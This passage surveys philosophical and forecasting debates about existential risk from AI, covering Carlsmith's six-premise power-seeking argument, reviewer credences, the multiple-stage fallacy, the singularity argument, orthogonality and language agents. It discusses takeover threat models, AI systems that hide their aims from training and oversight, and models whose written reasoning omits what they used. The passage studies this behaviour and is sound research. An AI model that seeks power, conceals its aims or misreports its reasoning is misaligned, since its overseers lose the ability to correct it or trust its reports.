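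The rule depends on an extra dollar being worth less in a richer world. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Philip Trammell has worked out one way this matters. If AI leads to new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may save for them, and rapid growth need not raise interest rates. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. Under the standard formula, it lowers the rate by about two percentage points if risk aversion is 2 and growth could easily turn out ten points higher or lower than expected.

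Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both existential catastrophes, but fear of them could push interest rates in opposite directions. If AI took power and left most people alive but poor, savings would be extremely valuable to them, provided that the AI respected property. Fear of that outcome would make people save more, which would lower rates.

Even a large danger of extinction might not show up in prices, because it is hard to profit from predicting it. Someone who expects interest rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of such bonds could lose about 60% of its value, and anyone betting against it would gain accordingly. But the bet pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money, which would not happen if a hidden AI killed everyone overnight.

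Chow and colleagues answered that a worried person can borrow instead. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that your income will otherwise stay the same. If you borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5, and borrowing is attractive at any interest rate below 100%. You can spend the money on yourself or give it to AI safety research now, so it doesn't matter whether the market ever agrees with you. This answers the objection for one person, but a few thousand worried people cannot borrow enough to move a market in which private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt. They would also have to repay the full amount if they were wrong.

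The test therefore works only if large investors have thought about the question. Chow and colleagues gave examples of market prices that seemed to reflect information the public didn't have. After America announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. But some people knew about the lithium, and their knowledge could have affected the price, whereas nobody has inside knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive or what it will do.

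Some large investors do study AI's effect on interest rates. The bond manager PIMCO argued in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower rates over the medium term by increasing saving and improving government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run. A fund manager can act on that forecast within a few years. Pension funds, insurers and central banks also hold government bonds because they need safe assets or because regulators require it, and they would keep buying them whatever they thought about extinction.

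## Putting probabilities on a six-premise argument

A single forecast of extinction does not show which step of the argument the forecaster doubts. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises, gives each a credence and multiplies the credences together. Carlsmith was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, and the foundation then asked other people to do the same.

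### The premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means its model of the world is accurate enough to predict how gaining or losing power over people would affect its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but doesn't represent anything beyond the board, so it doesn't qualify.

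| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
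| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that people permanently lose control given that AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

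The 20% doubt about premise 2 arises because an economy may be able to automate most work with specialised tools that don't plan. Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables.

Premise 3 can hold even if alignment is possible. Carlsmith thought developers might remove most power-seeking just by selecting hard against it during training, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. But he expected developers to choose systems by their behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning before premise 4 came true, but doubted that the least careful developers would respond to that warning.

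Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a sudden leap in AI capability, a single system that comes to dominate the world, or a machine that maximises a utility function, all of which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had often relied on. A philosopher who rejects all three assumptions still has to say which of the six premises is wrong.

He put little weight on the exact figure. Low guesses for the premises gave a product of about 1% and high guesses gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also considered the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

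In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He had earlier said he was considering a higher probability for premise 5, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to one in which people lose control. Doubling that probability from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the product to 10.3%.

### Four philosophers and an unpublished economist

Open Philanthropy told reviewers in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that it preferred even rough probabilities to words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their numbers. Four of them are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad. The table compares their probabilities with those of Carlsmith and of Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the report, and with the medians of 21 superforecasters who reviewed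 it later.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
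| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Wallace's total is a sixth of Levinstein's, and the whole difference comes from premise 1. If Wallace had given APS systems a 75% chance of being feasible by 2070, as Levinstein did, the first five premises would multiply to 12.8%, compared with Levinstein's 12.7%. The two philosophers disagreed about when the technology would arrive, but their estimates for the other steps, taken together, imply almost the same level of danger.

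Tarsney differs from Levinstein mostly on premise 4, where Tarsney is more optimistic that people will avoid a trillion dollars of damage. Tarsney also gives some weight to the possibility that humans ought to have handed power to the AI systems anyway, which makes premise 6 less certain.

Thorstad's total is about 500,000 times smaller than Levinstein's, even though both gave premise 1 exactly 75%. Premise 3 accounts for a factor of 650 and premise 5 for a factor of 100. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for Bostrom's claim that power helps with almost any goal. Without one, there is little reason to think that developers will find power-seeking hard to avoid. Thorstad was also sceptical that humanity could lose power permanently. His 0.5% for premise 5 is very low, given that it assumes misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and his 0.1% for premise 3 leaves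 almost no room for being wrong about a young technology. But even if both credences were ten times higher, the total would be only 0.002%.

An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in this format. The public table therefore shows premise by premise where four academic philosophers disagree, but has no such record for any academic economist.

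The other reviewers, most of whom work on AI or its governance, were just as divided. Their totals ranged from less than 0.001% (an anonymous computer scientist) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and later thought 4% was more accurate. The median of the twelve published totals is about 3%, but the mean is about 17% because three reviewers gave 30% or more. Jones's planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept 10% growth at the median risk but not at the mean.

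### The superforecasters' 1%

The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited the 21 superforecasters with funding from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. So they thought it quite likely that people would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones. They were more optimistic about what happens next, giving only a 5% chance that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage, against Carlsmith's 40%.

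They also gave a median of only 40% to premise 6, so many of them doubted that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. That doubt lowers the product of their medians less than their doubt about premise 5, which concerns disempowerment. Replacing their 40% for premise 6 with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%, while replacing their 5% for premise 5 with his 40% raises it to 1.7%.

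On a separate question, the same superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, more than double their 1% estimate for 2070. The later deadline explains some of the difference. The rest may come from catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, or from people giving higher estimates when a question has fewer parts.

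Carlsmith moved his probabilities only a little towards the superforecasters'. He had read their arguments and found few that changed his mind. He didn't know how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where they have less of a track record. He also saw premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting doesn't make someone an authority. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

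Still, Carlsmith accepted that if a high estimate from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, their low one should make him less confident. He pointed to markets and academic economists as similar evidence, since neither seemed to expect explosive growth. A participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which Carlsmith had cited as a parallel, doubted that the superforecasters there deserved so much deference. That participant's group had hardly debated, and most of its members had not studied the case for AI risk in depth.

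### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

Yudkowsky had described one way such calculations can go wrong, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of about 2%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

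Yudkowsky identified three mistakes people make when they assign probabilities to the stages of an event. They fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They forget that the event can come about by more than one route. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any error has to come from the numbers people put in, and it can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. If we don't know which world we are in, each step considered alone looks 50% likely, and multiplying those six estimates gives 1.6%. The true probability is 27%, nearly all of it from careless worlds. The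 correct conditional probabilities are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, because the first is evidence of carelessness, and about 90% for each of the others.

Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, $n$ steps will push any answer towards $1/2^n$, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gave 5%, but he had made his numbers consistent across the versions, so the match doesn't independently support the estimate.

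Soares also tried both versions. Three premises gave 77% and six gave 69%, and Soares thought that both figures were probably too low.

Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but the stated total is 65%. Changing any one credence would not close the gap, since even certainty that alignment is hard would raise the product only to 58%. If all of the 65% came from worlds with APS systems, and the chance that such systems are feasible was 77%, the other five premises would have to average about 97% each. Some of the gap may instead come from catastrophes outside the six premises, which Carlsmith's method leaves out by design. Kokotajlo also argued for deferring at least somewhat to people who are more pessimistic, which could raise the total without changing the credence in any premise.

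So the row is consistent with the fallacy but doesn't prove it. It also gives some idea of how large the effect might be. For Soares and Kokotajlo, the stated total is between 1.1 and 1.5 times the product. For the superforecasters it is about five times the product, though the product of the medians may differ from the median forecaster's own product. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to close the gap between Thorstad's answer and Levinstein's. The bias could be larger in reviewers who had never heard of it, because Soares and Kokotajlo had presumably already raised their credences to allow for it.

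Others defended the method. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chances of cryonics in many steps, and Yudkowsky had called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each step was conditional on the earlier ones, and he wanted to know how well such estimates usually perform before anyone called them fallacious. Another participant recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, used the method all the time. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* calls the fallacy only "purported" and makes a narrower criticism of Silver. According to the entry, his low early estimate may have been reasonable, but he was wrong to think that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still face even odds at each of the last two.

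### Survival in several steps

Soares's second objection was that the estimate depends on which outcome is broken into steps. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, but one could just as well list things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, while seeming just as moderate about each step as Carlsmith.

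Carlsmith had included a positive version of the argument in his report, but it only negated each premise, so that humanity would survive if any one of the six were false. Its 95% probability of survival is 100% minus the original 5%.

In reply, Carlsmith argued that some events do have many independent requirements, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. He found Soares's list useful but thought its force came from an unstated claim that humanity needs all three things. People might survive a short deadline if alignment turned out to be easy, for example. The boldest assumption in each version is therefore implicit in the choice of list, since Carlsmith's omits some routes to catastrophe and Soares's omits some routes to safety.

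Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose total was 30%, made the related complaint that asking whether particular systems will cause a disaster makes it easy to forget how many developers there are. He described safety from AI as a winning position, as in a board game, in which no developer anywhere is still likely to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters, but thought a full account of winning positions would raise too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI.

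### What the adjustable model added

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk team built its interactive version of these premises in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram of connected boxes. Users can enter their own credences, load any reviewer's answers, or fit a curve to the spread of answers and carry that spread through the calculation.

When the team replaced Carlsmith's six single numbers with increasingly wide ranges, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. It seems odd that knowing less about a danger would make it smaller. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had found the same effect and concluded that AI was less dangerous than people thought.

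Suppose an argument has two premises, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The product is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if each premise were given a probability of 50%. The mean is the right figure for the chance of catastrophe, so the extra uncertainty leaves that chance unchanged. If one lists the requirements for survival instead, the same procedure makes survival look less likely. The team concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion.

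The mean stays the same only if the answers to different premises are unrelated, as the software assumes. The general rule is

$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\operatorname{cov}(x,y),$$

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if people who give a high answer to one premise tend to give high answers to others. In the public table, they do. Nine reviewers gave a definite number for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers first and then averaging gives 11.2%. The assumption that the premises are unrelated therefore halves the risk.

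The software also lets users consider how often new species displace old ones, how often past predictions of doom came true, and how accurate earlier futurists were. Users decide how much weight to give these broader comparisons relative to Carlsmith's premises. Fellows at a workshop on the model wanted to weight the two equally, which would give the comparisons more weight than the default setting did.

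The fellows objected more strongly to the premises themselves. They thought a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural halfway point, because an AI could gain power through persuasion and legitimate business without causing any damage. Premise 3 also covered very different situations. Even if alignment was hard, some careful developers might succeed at it, and their systems could help defend against the rest. The fellows suggested splitting the premise into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also found "advanced capability" too vague and wanted separate estimates for hacking, propaganda and economic manipulation. An AI that learned to manipulate people before it could plan well might give useful warning, while one that could design a pathogen before it understood its own situation might cause a disaster without seeking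 power.

Carlsmith's calculation multiplies a series of probabilities and ignores timing. Another modeller revised it so that the order of events matters. In the revised version, either a catastrophe or a solution to alignment comes first and prevents the other. With survey answers from people interested in AI risk as inputs, this change lowered the estimated chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. The modeller assumed that a single discovery would solve alignment completely, which favours a safe outcome.

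Adjustable software thus moved part of the dispute from the numbers to the structure, as its makers had hoped, but it didn't produce the kind of agreement they had seen over the oil platforms.

### Which doubts remain in 2026

Several of the lowest totals depended heavily on premise 1. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (August 2021), Aschenbrenner gave it 25%. Ben Garfinkel gave it 30% and Wallace 10%. Those credences are no longer reasonable, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Carlsmith's definition requires near-complete automation of some task that brings power, so people can still dispute whether premise 1 is already true, but it only has to become true by 2070.

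Premise 2 has fared similarly. In a later forum debate, one critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only 80% to the idea that anyone would try to build agents. Others pointed out that his premise was narrower, since it concerns incentives to build systems with all three APS properties. One defender still reserved 5% or 10% for the possibility that some other design would be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. Another offered to bet that spending of more than a billion dollars a year would count as a strong incentive. Companies now spend far more than that on AI agents.

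The next table grants the first two premises outright and leaves each person's other credences alone.

| | Product of original credences | With premises 1 and 2 granted |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein | 11% | 23% |
| Wallace (without premise 6) | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
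| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace's figure rises more than twelvefold, while the superforecasters' hardly moves. Progress in AI therefore gives much more reason for concern to people who thought the technology was far away than to those who expected it and thought humanity would cope. These figures don't predict what the reviewers would say today, because someone surprised by the speed of progress might also worry more about having too little time for alignment, or be reassured by how actual systems behave.

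Another of Wallace's doubts has weakened. Wallace suspected that nobody could build an APS system without understanding its goals, and doubted that anyone would instil goals through something as crude as training data. Developers have since built very capable agents largely by training them on data and feedback, and still have only imperfect methods for checking what those agents are trying to do. Garfinkel's suggestion that developers could select for systems that don't seek power is harder to judge, because a power-seeking system that hid its aims would also be selected.

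Premises 4 and 5 remain open. AI agents have sometimes acted against their makers' wishes, but have caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Soares expected few useful warnings of that size, because there seemed to be only a narrow range of abilities at which an AI could do so much harm but not kill everyone. Soares also doubted that people would learn from such a warning, since Covid-19 had not led governments to ban risky virus research. Carlsmith thought that a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to bans, international agreements and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building. He pointed to the strong public reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less harm.

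Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless AI advanced very suddenly or many systems deceived people together. He thought other AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power would help. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report paid too little attention to the AI's own choice about whether to seize power. A system that is not yet overwhelmingly powerful would have to weigh what it could gain by seizing power against its chance of failing and what it could achieve by cooperating.

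## Philosophers' reconstructions of the argument and their objections

David Chalmers, who asked in 2023 for the case as explicit premises, had put one part of it in that form thirteen years earlier. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" stood for a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes as follows:

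1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Within decades of AI, there will be AI+.
3. Within decades of AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Every line of Chalmers's argument is conditional on there being no defeater, which he defines as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to make other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. He deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be true but almost trivial.

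Academics had mostly ignored the subject, and Chalmers hoped his article would bring it to philosophers' attention. A symposium on the article drew 26 contributions, and Chalmers replied to them in a second article.

Someone could deny premise 1 by arguing, as the philosopher John Searle did, that even a computer emulation of a human brain need not have a mind. Chalmers avoided that dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligent would change the world as much as one that also had a mind.

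### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Premise 3 comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on. This reasoning leaves open how large each improvement is. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines become a thousand times as intelligent after 73 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every generation still improves on the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

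Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person's would have led to nothing important.

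David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, found this far too little to support the growth that believers in an intelligence explosion expect. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and then becomes infinite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

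Research also tends to get harder. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but chip makers had to spend far more to keep up that pace because their research became eighteen times less productive. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks slow progress further. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Rapid growth can also stop, as it did with world population, which a 1960 model projected to become infinite by 2026.

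A calculation that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky helps show how much a speed explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. In it, the designers of computers are themselves programs, and they need two years of their own time to double a computer's speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two calendar years, and speed grows exponentially without exploding. If the work grows by less than a factor of two each time, the explosion still happens, but later.

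Thorstad's evidence that research gets harder is not enough to refute premise 3, because the premise depends on how quickly it gets harder. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson 2025) models this using $r$, the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. One estimate of $r$ has a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42, so progress might or might not accelerate.

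Their model also assumes that doubling the computing power available to AI researchers is roughly as good as doubling their number. A reader objected that identical copies of an AI, unlike newly hired researchers, bring no new ideas, training or background. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain, and that a company hiring many different people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would still have that engineer's blind spots.

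Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Chess and Go are poor examples because every extra 400 points on their Elo rating scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

If Thorstad is right to doubt premise 3, there is little danger that a machine will far surpass everyone within months, and people have more time to notice their mistakes. Some risk remains, however. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they consider easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

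### One word with two meanings

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to the step from superintelligence to catastrophe. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

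They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, which covers all human mental abilities, each to a greater degree. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. The conclusion then doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about machines that surpass people at everything, including thinking about what is worth doing, while premise 2 covers only how well a machine pursues a goal it already has.

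Müller and Cannon tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand might decide it was a waste of time.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is harmless because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI capable of those thoughts should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it would be capable of the first kind of thought but not the second.

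Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it will nearly always keep its goal. It might give the goal up if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and all its paperclips, and offered $10^{17}$ paperclips in return for obedience. The AI can therefore reflect on its goal, and even abandon it, without any interest in ethics.

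Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent AI could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to conclude that it isn't. A Go-playing AI could likewise consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, it will conclude that it isn't. If "bad" means more suffering, it may conclude that it is and proceed anyway, because avoiding suffering isn't one of its goals.

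The reply fails if there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it, and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that all three are true and would otherwise put the risk from AI at 10%. If the objective morality protects people, that person's estimate of the risk falls to 8%.

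A moral AI might not protect humans. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would convert human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Bostrom once suggested a compromise for that case, in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to producing pleasure.

Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. But goal drift would not in itself make an AI safe, because its goals could change to anything.

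Müller and Cannon object that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, without denying either premise. By itself, this objection weakens one argument and gives no reason to think a catastrophe less likely. They themselves say that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Premise 2 is also easily mistaken for a stronger claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", although the usual arguments concern only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are.

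### The argument without an explosion

Philosophers now commonly distinguish two arguments for catastrophic risk. The singularity argument is that human-level AI would be followed by rapid progress to far more capable systems. The power-seeking argument, a version of which Carlsmith set out, is that AI systems would seek power as a means to their goals.

The second argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though one would make power-seeking systems more dangerous. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as intelligent as a person, control large parts of the economy and many weapons. A conflict with these systems could destroy humanity even if Thorstad is right about self-improvement.

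The philosopher Leonard Dung published a compact version of the power-seeking argument in 2024. He argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition will lead them to do so. Because alignment is hard and many developers may build such systems, he concludes that some will be misaligned. He argues that these will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals, and that an AI that is capable of this and tries will succeed.

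The argument depends heavily on the number of developers. If twenty developers each have a 90% chance of aligning their systems, and their successes are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is only 12%.

Dung's last step, which looks like a truism, depends on what "capable" means. If it means that an AI could disempower humanity if nobody stopped it, the AI might try and fail, because people or other AI systems might resist. If it means that the AI would win against any resistance, the last step holds, but the first premise becomes much harder to establish. On this reading, a single misaligned system among twenty is also less alarming, since the other nineteen might help to stop it.

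Other philosophers doubt that AI systems would seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that Dung's paper, among others, relies on instrumental convergence, and argues that the leading defences of that thesis do not establish what the argument needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that two earlier critiques of this kind mainly find too little support for the claim that AI will seek power, and do not show that the claim is false.

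### Agents that write their plans down

In 2023, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that a new design, the language agent, makes alignment much easier. A language agent repeatedly calls a language model to decide what to do next, and it stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text.

A user can ask a language agent in English to organise a party, without inventing a numerical reward that the agent might maximise in some unwelcome way. Because its goal is a sentence that somebody wrote, the agent is also less likely to learn the wrong goal by accident, as the network in Yudkowsky's tank story did when it learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks. People can also read the agent's plans.

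According to this objection, misaligned agents are not hard to avoid, contrary to what both Dung and Carlsmith assume. If the objection is correct, the risk itself is lower.

Later evidence has weakened the case. Developers now train many agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which brings back the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

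An incomplete record can still be useful. If a system revealed a dangerous plan in its notes a quarter of the time, there would be a 94% chance of it doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. But the attempts would not be independent if the system had learned what its overseers look for. This is one reason for interpretability, the direct study of a model's internal workings. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it for philosophers alongside other approaches, including ways to build systems that will let people shut them down.

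Goldstein is less hopeful about alignment in a later paper with Cappelen and Hawthorne. They find existing techniques uninspiring and cite Google DeepMind's list of almost 100 alignment failures.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic about training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare it to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes, yet people invented contraception. They expect AI systems to end up with aims just as far from the ones their makers trained them for.

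The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short online review that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in many situations and correct what they don't like. He also thought the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment to an attempted takeover, since an AI with odd aims might prefer a safe share of the world's resources to a risky fight for all of them. These are reasons to reject near-certain doom, but they don't make the risk negligible, because a system that behaves well only while it is weak could pass the tests.

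### Four ways to survive

It is easy to call a story about the end of humanity speculative. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reverse the burden of proof and ask the sceptics how humanity will survive. They find four main answers:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
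- Oversight: some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity perishes only if all four fail. The chance of doom is therefore the product of four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's probabilities that each story succeeds:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
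|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories, but this is true of only some sceptics. If each story has a 68% chance of success, the chance of doom is about 1%, which was the superforecasters' figure for Carlsmith's argument. Thorstad's figure of 0.00002% requires about 98% confidence in every story.

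Recent progress in AI has made the technical plateau very hard to believe in. A moderate optimist who rules it out, but still gives each of the other three possibilities a 50% chance, should double their estimate of the chance of doom from 6.25% to 12.5%.

A ban would need wide agreement that AI is dangerous, and countries and companies would have to stop racing one another. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might bring this about, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But fatal accidents don't always lead to bans, since cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

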